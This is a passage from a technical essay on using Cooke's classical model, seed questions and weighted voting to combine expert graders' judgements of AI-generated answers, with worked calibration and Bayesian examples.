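Cooke set out this form in his 1991 book, and Hanea and Nane restate it in their 2019 paper. The analyst divides the scale from 0 to 1 into bins, such as ten with midpoints 0.05, 0.15, up to 0.95. In the original design, the expert places each event in a bin, but in practice analysts ask for a probability and choose the bin themselves.

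For bin i, let pᵢ be its probability, nᵢ the number of seed answers that the grader put there and sᵢ the share of those that were in fact correct. The distance between the observed share and the stated probability is

I(sᵢ, pᵢ) = sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ) + (1 − sᵢ) ln((1 − sᵢ) / (1 − pᵢ))

The analyst multiplies each distance by 2nᵢ and adds up the results:

Σ 2nᵢ I(sᵢ, pᵢ)

If the grader's probabilities are right and the answers are independent, this sum approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each bin. The calibration score is again the probability of a sum at least as large. The quantile form has three degrees of freedom for four intervals because the four shares must add up to 1, whereas here the share of correct answers in one bin does not constrain the share in another.

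The approximation needs many seeds. By a rule of thumb that Hanea and Nane quote, nᵢpᵢ and nᵢ(1 − pᵢ) should both be at least 4 in every bin. The bins at 0.05 and 0.95 then need 80 answers each, and all ten bins together need 288. When Hanea and Nane simulated forecasters whose probabilities were exactly right, scores from ten questions were above 0.8 more often than they were below 0.3. With an accurate test, scores below 0.3 would have been more common. Empty bins probably explain much of this, since they add degrees of freedom but nothing to the sum.

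These demands may be why the form has rarely been used. In 2019, Hanea and Nane knew of only a couple of real applications, and Excalibur, the standard software for the classical model, doesn't include this form.

The information score also changes. For discrete events, the model uses entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. With two outcomes, the score measures how far the grader's probabilities are from 50-50, so a grader who states probability r has information I(r, 0.5).

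### An accurate grader and a well-calibrated one

A grader needs two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Discrimination is the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and it corresponds to the rain forecasters' resolution. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) includes a simulated language model whose confidence is well calibrated but only moderately discriminating. If the model withheld doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, it would also withhold 52% of its correct ones.

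A grader can gain weight from one of the two abilities and lose it from the other. Suppose that grader A gives half of the seeds a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and that 80% of the answers in the first group and 20% in the second are correct. Grader B gives half of the seeds 0.6 and the other half 0.4, and 60% and 40% of those answers are correct, respectively. A is overconfident, but she tells right from wrong much better than B, who is perfectly calibrated.

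By symmetry, A's two bins have the same distance:

I(0.8, 0.9) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.0942 + 0.1386 = 0.0444

With 10 seeds, each bin holds five answers, so her statistic is 2 × 5 × 0.0444 + 2 × 5 × 0.0444 = 0.888. A chi-square variable with two degrees of freedom exceeds x with probability e^(−x/2), so her calibration score is e^(−0.444) = 0.641. B's observed shares equal his probabilities, so his statistic is 0 and his calibration score is 1.

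Their information scores are

A: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.5290 − 0.1609 = 0.368

B: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.1094 − 0.0893 = 0.0201

A's weight is therefore 0.641 × 0.368 = 0.236 and B's is 1 × 0.0201 = 0.0201. A has about 12 times B's weight, which seems reasonable.

Now suppose they grade 100 seeds and do exactly as well as before. The distances and information scores stay the same, but A's statistic is ten times as large, 8.88. Her calibration score falls to e^(−4.44) = 0.0118 and her weight to 0.0118 × 0.368 = 0.00434. B's weight is still 0.0201, about 4.6 times hers. With a cut-off of 0.05 on the calibration score, A has no weight.

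| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.6 or 0.4 |
| Right | 80% | 60% |
| Information score | 0.368 | 0.0201 |
| Calibration score, 10 seeds | 0.641 | 1 |
| Weight, 10 seeds | 0.236 | 0.0201 |
| Calibration score, 100 seeds | 0.0118 | 1 |
| Weight, 100 seeds | 0.00434 | 0.0201 |

Each extra seed lowers A's calibration score by about 4%, and the two graders' weights cross at about 65 seeds. This happens because the extra seeds make the analyst more certain that A's 0.9 should have been 0.8, not because either grader has changed.

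The example gives B a little too much weight, because real counts vary. A perfectly calibrated grader's score averages about 0.5 when there are many seeds, so B would typically have a little over twice A's weight.

A's calibration score also depends on how many degrees of freedom the analyst uses. If the scale has ten bins and the analyst uses ten degrees of freedom, even though A and B fill only two bins, A's score on 100 seeds is 0.54 instead of 0.012, and she keeps about ten times B's weight. But her score is higher only because the analyst counted the empty bins, which would also raise the scores of much worse graders.

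The shift in weight makes the panel less accurate on the target answers. With the weights from 100 seeds, A has 18% of the total and B has 82%. If A gives an answer a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.4, the pool's probability is 0.18 × 0.9 + 0.82 × 0.4 = 0.49, so the pool's verdict matches B's. This happens whenever A and B disagree, although A would be right in 73% of those cases if their errors were independent. The panel would be right 60% of the time, compared with 80% for A alone.

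Measures that take discrimination into account favour A however many seeds there are. Her average Brier score is 0.17, which is better than B's 0.24. The AUC is the chance that a grader gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. It is 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, and guessing would give 0.5. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) used the AUC and a measure of calibration to score people's confidence in model answers. Both improved when the researchers chose explanations that matched the model's confidence. A grader's probabilities may therefore depend on how an answer is worded as well as on what she knows.

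The information score measures how much discrimination a grader claims, so it can't show how much the grader actually has. B's claim is accurate, but A overstates her discrimination, and only the calibration score can correct for that. Its penalty grows with the number of seed questions.

Mild underconfidence is no safer. A grader who gives only probabilities of 0.9 or 0.1, and always favors the correct verdict, has a calibration score of 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 on 10 seeds, lower than A's score with two mistakes. On 100 seeds, her score is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, and B would have roughly 2,000 times her weight.

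This follows from using a p-value as a weight. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) notes that the calibration score becomes more discriminating as the number of seeds grows. Here, "discriminating" means separating well-calibrated experts from poorly calibrated ones, however small the difference. It does not mean telling a sound answer from a flawed one.

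More seeds can also improve the pool. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), the experts were language models answering questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Cooke's weights gave 85.85% accuracy with five seeds per subject and 87.42% with fifty. Extra seeds also help an analyst recognize bad experts. They make the pool worse when the more accurate expert is the less well calibrated one.

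### Which repairs work

The model already includes one remedy. To compare two experts who answered different numbers of seeds, the analyst keeps each expert's observed shares but uses the smaller number of seeds in the statistic for both. Cooke calls this equalizing the power of the tests. A panel of graders needs this adjustment if some finish more seeds than others. Without it, a grader who performed identically to A but stopped after 10 seeds would have 54 times A's weight.

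Lowering the power is a much less convincing solution to the problem between A and B, who both graded 100 seeds. If the analyst calculates as if there were only 10 seeds, A gets back her 12-to-1 advantage. At 30 she would have about five times B's weight, and at 65 their weights would be equal, so the analyst's choice of number decides which grader has more weight. Lower power also protects graders who deserve their low scores. Suppose grader C says 0.9 or 0.1 but is right only 60% of the time. On 100 seeds, C's calibration score is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. At a power of 10 seeds, it is 0.045, and without a cut-off C would have four-fifths of B's weight. In his 1991 book, Cooke treats power as something analysts may optimize, but Hanea and Nane advise reducing it only to compare scores across studies with different numbers of seeds.

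In their 2019 paper, Hanea and Nane propose a test that compares the total number of events that occurred with the total that the expert's probabilities imply. They can calculate its distribution exactly, even for ten seeds, but the test can give the best and worst graders on a panel the same score. A would score 1 with any number of seeds, but only because her 0.9s are too high by as much as her 0.1s are too low. A grader who gave 0.9 to answers that were correct 10% of the time and 0.1 to answers that were correct 90% of the time would also score 1.

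Recalibration corrects A's actual fault, which is overconfidence. The analyst sees from the seeds that A's 0.9 should be 0.8 and her 0.1 should be 0.2, and replaces her numbers. Her calibration score on those seeds becomes 1, and her information score falls to I(0.8, 0.5) = 0.193 because she no longer claims more than she knows. She then has 9.6 times B's weight, whether there are 10 seeds or 100.

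With 10 seeds, though, the correction depends mostly on luck. Even if the analyst pools the two bins, A has an 11% chance of getting all ten right, and the analyst would then treat her as infallible. She has a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right, which would make her look no better than B. With 100 seeds, the standard error of her accuracy is only four percentage points. Fortunately, A needs the correction only in the 100-seed case, because with 10 seeds she outweighs B without it.

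The analyst must also test the correction on fresh seeds, because anyone would be perfectly calibrated on the seeds used to make it. With 100 seeds, the analyst could use half to set A's new probabilities and the other half to score them. Even if the analyst wrongly set them to 0.85 and 0.15 based on the first half, A's calibration score on the second half would be 0.64 if she was again right 80% of the time.

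Once the analyst has recalibrated every grader, their calibration scores differ mostly by chance, and the weights depend mainly on how well each grader tells right answers from wrong. That is arguably what a panel of graders needs, but calibration no longer dominates the weights as Cooke intended. Recalibration also removes the reward for stating honest probabilities. A grader who always writes 0.9 when she means 0.8 loses nothing, and one who learns of the correction and starts adjusting her own numbers will make the correction inaccurate. The correction also assumes that graders are as overconfident on the target answers as on the seeds, which may be false if the targets are harder.

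Training avoids the first two problems because the grader makes the correction herself. It also helps even if it only partly succeeds. If A learned to say 0.85 and 0.15, her calibration score on 100 seeds would be 0.41 and she would have 5.4 times B's weight. B's weight would overtake hers only at almost 290 seeds, more than any panel is likely to grade.

It is less certain that training makes experts that much better calibrated. Goossens and Cooke describe a procedure that includes a training session before the experts answer, and Hanea and Nane recommend practice questions, either from the experts' field or on something familiar like the weather. Yet of 322 experts in the Delft panels before 2006, 73% had calibration scores below 0.05. Those experts gave quantiles, and some may have had little training, so the figure is only a rough guide to how well calibrated graders' probabilities would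 be.

Training also has to come before scoring. The calibration test treats an expert's answers as independent, and Cooke points out that they no longer are if the expert adjusts them after seeing results. Graders therefore need to grade practice answers with feedback first, then seed answers without it. Once the analyst has revealed whether a practice answer is correct, she can't use it as a seed for the same graders.

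## Where seed answers come from and how many are needed

A seed answer is useful only if the analyst knows whether it is correct and the graders can't remember or look this up. Few answers meet both conditions in the fields where panels are most needed. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), a paper about online workers, notes that researchers typically use crowds for problems whose true answers are hard to obtain. It also warns that workers flag test questions repeated from a small pool. Scientists in a narrow field may recognize a seed the first time they see it.

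### Five ways to know the answer in advance

The easiest seeds to make are sound answers with a planted error, such as a reversed inequality or a citation to a paper that doesn't contain the claim. The analyst chooses the type of error and knows exactly where it is. The side-channel question also yields a matched pair. The AI's answer that the C function has no leak is wrong, but it becomes correct by the same standard if the analyst replaces `&&` with `&`, which always evaluates both tests. A grader who passes the answer for both versions has not noticed the operator.

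Planted errors test graders' vigilance more than their judgement, because the rest of the answer still fits the original, correct step, and a reader may spot the contradiction without knowing the field. An analyst also can't plant a mistake that everyone in the field, including the analyst, overlooks.

Computation gives the most reliable answer key. An analyst can run the code, repeat the calculation or have a proof checker such as Lean verify a formal proof. These seeds test whether a grader notices errors in algebra, units, code and logic, but not whether she can tell that the calculation was the wrong one to do. For example, a program can confirm that a stress figure was calculated correctly even if the formula doesn't apply to the material. Similarly, a proof checker guarantees only that the formal statement has been proved, so a person still has to decide whether that statement means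 the same as the original question.

Results that are not yet public come closest to the classical model's ideal. According to Hanea and Nane, the best seeds are questions on the panel's own subject whose answers appear after the panel has met, and the last resort is questions on a neighbouring subject whose answers already exist. An analyst could have an AI model predict the outcome of an experiment that a laboratory has finished but not reported. Graders can't look up the result, so the seed tests how well they judge a claim on its merits. However, a correct prediction may rest on bad reasoning, and a grader who rightly distrusts that reasoning then loses marks.

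Unpublished results help less in mathematics. The First Proof organizers had proofs for all ten of their problems, so they knew the statements were true, but they still needed referees to judge whether an AI's different proof was valid.

The analyst can ask a paper's authors to grade answers about it. They know what they measured and how broadly they meant their conclusions to apply, so they are good at catching misreported results and exaggerated claims. They are less reliable judges of whether the paper is sound, and they may mark down an answer that rightly criticizes their method. If graders can consult the paper, these seeds test close reading more than expertise.

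Many scholarly faults have no outside check. For example, only specialists can judge whether an answer about superconductors leaves out essential evidence or gives a disputed theory too much credit. The analyst needs a separate panel to judge such faults. The panel can cover every type of error except those its own members make.

### When the key is itself a majority

That exception can reverse the classical model's ranking of graders. Suppose that ten of 20 seeds are correct and ten are wrong, and that four of the wrong ones contain a mistake most specialists overlook. A sharp grader catches all four mistakes. She gives ten seeds a 0.9 probability of being correct, and nine of them are. She gives the other ten 0.1, and one of them is correct. A typical grader gives the same probabilities, except that he misses the four mistakes and gives those answers 0.9. Both graders use only 0.9 and 0.1,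 so their information scores are equal and only their calibration scores differ.

Against the true key, her observed shares match her probabilities exactly, so she scores 1. He scores 0.03 because only nine of the 14 answers he rated at 0.9 are correct.

Now suppose the key is the majority verdict of three specialists who overlook the same four mistakes. The key marks those answers as correct, so five of the ten answers she rated at 0.1 now count as correct. The statistic for that group is 2 × 10 × I(0.5, 0.1) = 10.2, so her calibration score falls to e^(−5.1) = 0.006, while his rises to 0.82.

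| Key | Sharp grader's score | Typical grader's score | Ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0.03 | 32 to 1 in her favour |
| Majority of similar specialists | 0.006 | 0.82 | 136 to 1 in his favour |

With the second key, the calibration score rewards agreement with the specialists who wrote the key. This is worse than a simple majority vote, in which she would at least have had her own vote. Keeping only the seeds on which the adjudicators were unanimous would not help, because three people with the same blind spot would still agree with each other.

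Crowdsourcing projects sometimes build such keys deliberately. *SemStyle* (2018), a study of computer-written image captions, revised or removed test questions that workers consistently got wrong and added questions on which all three annotators had agreed. This is reasonable for captions, because ordinary readers' reactions are much of what the study was meant to measure. For a scholarly question, a seed that most graders miss may have a faulty key or may be the most valuable seed in the set, and the analyst can find out which only by rechecking the evidence.

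Agreement is a good guide when people err independently. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, point out that methods that score workers by their agreement with one another can be almost as good as methods that use the true answers. But agreement can't reveal a bias that everyone shares. In one of their data sets, 155 undergraduates estimated the prices of 80 household items, and all of them tended to guess too low, which was detectable only by comparing their estimates with known prices.

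An adjudicating panel therefore needs something the graders lack, such as the raw data, expertise in a different specialty or several more hours per answer. Otherwise, the analyst is measuring how well the graders agree with a similar panel.

### How many seeds

Cooke originally recommended 8 to 10 quantile seeds, regardless of the number of targets. Hanea and Nane would use at least 15 for a panel with up to 35 targets and a full day available. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, experts answered 7 to 17 seeds, most often 10.

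So few seeds can reveal only large differences between experts. By Cooke's rules of thumb, which come from his simulations, it takes about 20 seeds to separate good experts from a severely overconfident one, whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time. Ten are enough only if that expert's estimates are also heavily biased in one direction. With five seeds, the severely overconfident expert outscores a perfectly calibrated one 24% of the time. If the overconfident expert's ranges contain the true value 80% of the time, even 50 seeds aren't enough to tell the two apart reliably.

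Weights also depend heavily on individual seeds. In one panel of eight experts and 23 seeds, the leading expert had 77% of the weight. When Cooke removed one seed at a time, that share ranged from 41% to 100%. *Cooke's Classical Model* (de Nooy, 2025) examined 49 studies and found that some of the model's pools became more stable with more seeds, while others showed no clear trend.

Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014), in *The effect of the number of seed variables*, suggest that there may be a maximum useful number of seeds. They repeatedly set the weights with some of a study's seeds and tested those weights on the rest. The overconfident but accurate grader A, who lost her lead over B at about 65 seeds, shows one way that more seeds could fail to help.

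All these figures are for quantile seeds, and a yes-or-no seed gives the analyst less information. A quantile seed shows whether the true value fell inside the expert's 90% range and whether it fell above or below her median. If she is well calibrated, the first outcome has odds of nine to one and carries 0.47 bits of information, while the second is like a fair coin toss and carries one bit, for a total of 1.47. When a grader gives a seed answer a 0.9 probability of being correct, finding out whether it is correct provides only 0.47 bits, about a third as much.

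Yes-or-no seeds also provide less evidence about each probability a grader uses. Every quantile seed tests the same set of four probabilities, so ten seeds test that set ten times. If a grader uses five different probabilities across ten yes-or-no seeds, each is tested only twice on average. This is why the rule of thumb for the ten-bin form is 288 seeds.

A simpler calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose that one grader's verdicts are right 90% of the time and another's 80%. On ten seeds, the worse grader gets more right than the better one 16% of the time and ties with her another 21%. For the expected gap to equal two standard errors, the number of seeds must be

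n = 4 × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₁ − q₂)²

where q₁ and q₂ are the graders' accuracies and their errors are independent. With 0.9 and 0.8, n is 100.

### What the seeds cost

A panel has limited hours, and every seed takes time from the targets. Liu and colleagues worked out the best division for workers who estimate numbers, when each worker answers ℓ items and k of them are controls, their term for seeds. In their simplest model, each worker has a constant bias, which the analyst estimates from the controls and subtracts. The mean squared error on the targets is then proportional to

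(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

More controls reduce the numerator, because the analyst can estimate each worker's bias more accurately, but they also leave fewer answers for the targets. The error is smallest when k is close to the square root of ℓ. A worker who answers 100 items should get about nine controls, or about 15 if workers also differ in how erratic they are.

The rule fitted predictions of American football scores well, but the price estimates needed more controls than it implied. Liu and colleagues also tested a method that can work with fewer controls because it learns about workers from their answers to the targets. When they deliberately gave it the wrong model of the workers' errors, it needed almost half of all items as controls.

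For graders, the square-root rule is at best a lower limit, because it assumes numerical answers and leaves out the p-value in Cooke's weights. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) covers yes-or-no labels, with a simulation of 31 workers, 1,000 items and ten control questions. The combined labels became more accurate with more control questions. With ten control questions, a method that penalized workers whose reliability was still uncertain chose fewer than ten workers and did better than one that filled every available place with the top scorers.

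Suppose that nine graders have to settle 60 target answers and need half an hour for each, which would be quick for a research-level proof. The targets alone take 270 hours. The table has the added cost of enough seeds to tell two graders apart, by the formula above:

| Accuracy of the two graders | Seeds | Extra hours for the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 15 | 68 |
| 90% and 70% | 30 | 135 |
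| 90% and 80% | 100 | 450 |
| 90% and 85% | 348 | 1,566 |

Fifteen seeds can identify a grader who is close to guessing, and they add a quarter to the panel's work. Ranking the competent graders takes far more work than grading the targets. The table excludes the time needed to produce the key. If three adjudicators each spent an hour per seed, 100 seeds would add another 300 hours.

The analyst could instead drop the 100 seeds and use all 720 hours on the 60 targets, which is enough time for 24 verdicts on each. If graders are independent and each right 70% of the time, going from nine verdicts to 23 would raise the majority's accuracy from 90% to 98%. But few narrow fields have 23 willing graders, and their errors may not be independent. Seeds make more sense for a standing panel that will grade hundreds of answers, since the analyst only has to work out the weights once.

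### Seeds that resemble the targets

Weights from seeds are useful only if graders who do well on the seeds also do well on the targets. Colson and Cooke warn against almanac questions, such as the population of Venice. Experts answer these no better than other people, and their scores don't predict how well they do in their own field.

Sometimes the analyst has to take seed questions from a neighbouring topic. Hanea and Nane describe a study of a parasite that had newly appeared in one species of oyster, so no data existed. The analysts asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and about a related parasite in the first species. If the targets span several sub-disciplines, Hanea and Nane advise balancing the seeds among them or using separate panels. They also want seeds that make experts weigh several uncertainties instead of recalling a fact.

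For AI answers, the mix of errors in the seeds matters as much as their field. Suppose one grader judges 95% of answers correctly when the issue is a calculation and 50% when it is a concept, while another judges 70% and 80% correctly. Planted and computed errors are easiest to make for calculations, so 80% of the seeds might involve calculations. The first grader would be right on 86% of the seeds and the second on 72%. But if 80% of the targets involve concepts, the first would be right on 59% of them and the second on 78%, so the analyst would have given more weight to the grader who is less accurate on the targets.

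The share of wrong answers among the seeds also has to match the share among the targets. Suppose 80% of the targets are correct, and a grader never faults a correct answer but finds the error in only half of the flawed ones. Among 100 targets, she would find no fault in 90, of which 80 are correct, so she is right to give those 90 a probability of 0.89 of being correct. The analyst then tests her on 40 seeds, half of them flawed. She finds no fault in 30 and gives them the same probability, but only 20 are correct. Her calibration score is about 0.005, so a cut-off of 0.05 would exclude her, although her probabilities are right for the targets.

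An analyst can't know the share of correct targets beforehand but can estimate it from the AI model's record on similar questions. Mixing seeds and targets in random order also helps, because graders then can't easily treat them differently and are equally tired for both.

### A case study from ecology

In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) describe how hard it is to find good seeds. They applied the classical model to 58 volunteers in eight groups, who had answered 13 questions by email about what upcoming surveys of the Great Barrier Reef would find, such as how much of the coral at a particular reef would be bleached. Although scientists monitor the reef closely, the team struggled to find questions whose answers would arrive within three to six months.

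Existing data would have been quicker to use, but experts working remotely may find the source, as happened in another of the team's studies. Graders working at home could do the same. When the seed answers already exist, Hanea and Nane recommend that a facilitator sit with each expert, at least by video.

Two questions about counts caused a different problem because their true answers were zero. The classical model needs distinct quantiles, so the analysts had replaced experts' zeros with positive numbers as small as 0.00001. The true answers therefore fell below every expert's range, even if the expert had predicted zero. The team then changed both true values to 0.000011 and rescored everyone. With equal weighting, the median group's calibration score rose from 0.36 to more than 0.53.

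Two badly coded seeds out of 13 had therefore distorted the scores of whole groups. A partly correct seed answer could similarly distort the scores of a panel of graders if they used a different standard for correctness from the one used in the key. Hemming and colleagues advise having at least two people who know the field review the seeds, and Hanea and Nane recommend a trial run. Reviewers and trial participants can't join the panel because they know the seeds, which is a real loss in a field with a dozen experts.

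Performance weighting modestly improved scores in the reef study. The median group's combined score was 0.41 with equal weighting, 0.50 with optimized global weights and 0.60 with optimized item weights. The median calibration score was the same for all three, so the gain came from narrower distributions. However, the team measured the gain on the same 13 questions it used to set the weights, so it is weak evidence of how the weights would perform on new questions. The team also calls for research into how far seed questions can differ from the target questions and still be a useful test.

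### Seeds from one paper or one model

Good seeds are hard to obtain, so an analyst may want to take several from the same paper. But the calibration score's p-value assumes that the seeds are independent, so a low score can mean either that the expert's probabilities are wrong or only that the seeds were related.

Suppose that 20 seeds come from four papers, five from each, and that a grader gives every answer a probability of 0.8. All five answers about a paper are correct if she has understood it and wrong if she has misread it. She understands 80% of papers, so her probabilities are exactly right. But the number of correct answers can only be 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20. Her calibration score is 0.59 if it is 15, 0.003 if it is 10 or 20, and lower still if it is 0 or 5. The chance of exactly 15 is 41%, so this perfectly calibrated grader will score 0.003 or less 59% of the time.

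If the analyst counted each paper as one trial, a total of 10 or 20 would give her a score of 0.18. Real seeds are rarely so closely tied. When m seeds come from one paper and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, they are worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent seeds. With five seeds per paper and a correlation of 0.3, that is 2.3 per paper, so the 20 seeds count as about nine. The analyst could then reduce the power of the test, scoring the 20 seeds as if there were nine. The difficulty is that estimating the correlation itself takes many seeds.

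Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, says that independence is something the analyst wants from an expert rather than an assumption about her, because a good expert shouldn't need to learn from the test. That is a reasonable reply when an expert widens her ranges after a run of surprises. It doesn't apply when the seeds come from a single paper, because the analyst created that dependence by choosing them.

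Answers from a single AI model can share the same kind of error even when their topics are unrelated. If the model often glosses over the hardest step, a grader's success on many of the seeds will depend on whether they know to check that step. Using one seed per paper and several models reduces the problem. But if all the targets come from one model, representative seeds have to come from it too, and the analyst should then treat them as a smaller number of independent seeds.

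## How calibration weights and majority decide the same cases

Even an analyst who knew exactly how often each grader is right would have to decide how much more weight to give a good grader than a mediocre one. Majority agreement and the classical model weight graders differently. Probability theory gives a third weighting, which is the best possible if graders' errors are independent. We assume from here on that they are, meaning that, given whether an answer is correct, one grader's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's.

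### The best weights for independent votes

Take a grader who is right with probability p, whether the answer in front of her is correct or incorrect. She is p/(1 − p) times as likely to say "correct" about a correct answer as about an incorrect one. For a grader who is right 90% of the time, that ratio is 9. By Bayes' rule, the analyst multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by the ratio if she says "correct" and divides by it if she says "incorrect". With independent errors, the analyst can do this for each grader in turn. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

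ln(final odds) = ln(initial odds) + Σ ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) for graders who say "correct" − Σ ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) for graders who say "incorrect"

Each vote therefore has the log-odds weight ln(p/(1 − p)). If correct and incorrect answers are equally common, the initial term is zero, and the analyst accepts an answer when the weights in favour exceed the weights against. Nitzan and Paroush showed in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) that no other way of combining the verdicts is right more often. If 80% of answers are correct, the analyst adds ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to the side in favour, but the graders' weights stay the same.

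Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the example of five people, two of them right 90% of the time and three 60%. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, the best member alone 90%, and a vote with log-odds weights 92.7%. In the weighted vote, the two strong members decide whenever they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. Many other weights produce the same verdicts, including 0.47 for each strong member and 0.02 for each weak one.

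Although a grader's weight depends only on her own accuracy, her influence also depends on the other graders' weights. Shapley and Grofman also consider three people with accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. Their weights are 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85, so the most accurate person outweighs the other two together and should decide alone. If the least accurate improves to 0.65, her weight rises to 0.62. Any two can then outvote the third, so the weighted rule gives the same decisions as simple majority.

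According to Berend and Sapir's *Between the expert and majority rules*, majority is the best rule for a panel of odd size n exactly when the weaker (n + 1)/2 members have at least as much total weight as the stronger (n − 1)/2. Panels of equally good graders always meet this condition, but mixed panels usually don't. Berend and Sapir cite a simulation by Nitzan and Paroush of five-person panels, with each member's accuracy drawn at random between 50% and 100%. Majority was the best rule for only 2.2% of the panels, while following the most accurate member alone was best for 19.9%. These figures don't show how much accuracy majority loses on the other panels, which may be very little.

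### Estimating accuracy without seeds

An analyst can estimate each grader's accuracy from seed answers or from the votes alone. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the votes-only method for patient records, where several doctors take the same history and nobody knows the true response.

It works because good graders agree with one another more often than poor ones do. Suppose that half of the answers are correct and that three graders have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The strong grader agrees with each weak one on 58% of answers, and the weak ones agree with each other on 52%. Let c be twice an agreement rate minus 1, which makes the three values 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. For two independent graders, c equals (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1), so the analyst can solve for the strong grader's accuracy:

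(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64

This gives p₁ = 0.9 or p₁ = 0.1. The analyst has to rule out the second solution by assuming that most graders do better than chance.

Dawid and Skene's full method allows each grader to have one error rate on correct answers and another on incorrect ones. It proceeds in four steps:

1. The analyst gives every answer a provisional probability of being correct, such as the share of graders who passed it.
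2. Using these probabilities, the analyst estimates how often each grader passes correct and incorrect answers, and what share of all answers is correct.
3. The analyst puts those estimates into Bayes' rule to get a new probability for every answer.
4. The analyst repeats the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through an example of the third step, here with graders in place of their annotators. Only 20% of the answers are correct. The first grader passes 75% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, the second 65% and 30%, and the third 90% and 20%. The first two pass an answer and the third fails it. The two possibilities then have relative weights of

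correct: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

incorrect: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

The probability that the answer is correct is therefore 0.11, although the majority passed it. This is partly because few answers are correct, but even if half were, the probability would be only 0.34, because the third grader is so much better than the other two.

Separate error rates also let the analyst use biased graders. Suppose a strict grader passes 40% of correct answers and 2% of incorrect ones. She is right only 69% of the time on an even mix of correct and incorrect answers, but when she passes an answer, its odds of being correct rise twentyfold. A grader who passes 90% of correct answers and 90% of incorrect ones provides no information, so the method gives her grades no weight.

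The method needs no seeds, but it needs many shared answers. In the example with three graders, the analyst would need about 2,500 answers before 52% agreement was two standard errors above chance. Larger panels need fewer answers because they contain more pairs. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, had ten language models judge between 1,100 and 4,000 items per task. Weights estimated this way raised accuracy from 56.1% to 73.7% on one task and made no difference on another. A panel of scientists with 60 target answers provides far less data. The method also treats graders' agreement as evidence of accuracy when they agree because they share a misconception.

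### One strong grader against four or six

Suppose a strong grader, who is right 90% of the time, says an answer is wrong, while four weak graders, each right 60% of the time, say it is correct. All five are perfectly calibrated, so the strong grader gives the answer a 0.1 probability of being correct and each weak grader gives it 0.6. Correct and incorrect answers are equally common.

Under majority agreement, the answer passes by four votes to one. With log-odds weights it fails, because the strong grader's vote against it has a weight of ln 9 = 2.20, more than the other four votes' combined weight of 4 × ln 1.5 = 1.62. The odds that the answer is correct are 1.5⁴/9 = 0.5625, a probability of 0.36.

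In the classical model, all five graders have a calibration score of 1, so only their information scores separate them. These are 0.368 for the strong grader and 0.0201 for each weak one. Her share of the weight is 0.368/(0.368 + 4 × 0.0201) = 82%, and the pooled probability is

0.82 × 0.1 + 0.18 × 0.6 = 0.19

The answer fails again, but the pool makes it look much worse than it is. An unweighted average of the five probabilities would be exactly 0.5.

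Now add two more weak graders who also say that the answer is correct:

| | One against four | One against six |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | accept | accept |
| Log-odds weights, for and against | 1.62 and 2.20 | 2.43 and 2.20 |
| Probability by Bayes' rule | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Strong grader's share of the classical weight | 82% | 75% |
| Probability in the classical pool | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability with equal weighting | 0.50 | 0.53 |

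By Bayes' rule, six independent weak graders are just enough to overrule the strong one. In the classical pool, six barely change the result, and it would take 74 to push the probability that the answer is correct above one half. By then, the true odds that it is correct would be more than a trillion to one.

The two weighted rules disagree when all six weak graders oppose the strong one. This happens on fewer than 1% of answers, so it has little effect on the panel's accuracy. Over a long run of answers, the seven graders would be right 90.1% of the time with log-odds weights, 90.0% with the classical model and 79% under majority. An analyst who only wants verdicts could ignore the difference between the weighted rules, but one who wants probabilities can't, because the pool gives 0.22 to an answer that is slightly more likely to be correct than not.

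### Why an average can't accumulate evidence

This is partly because a linear pool is an average, so its probability can't exceed the highest probability any grader states. If the six weak graders were the whole panel and all said "correct", Bayes' rule would give a probability of 0.92, but their average would be 0.6, however many such graders there were.

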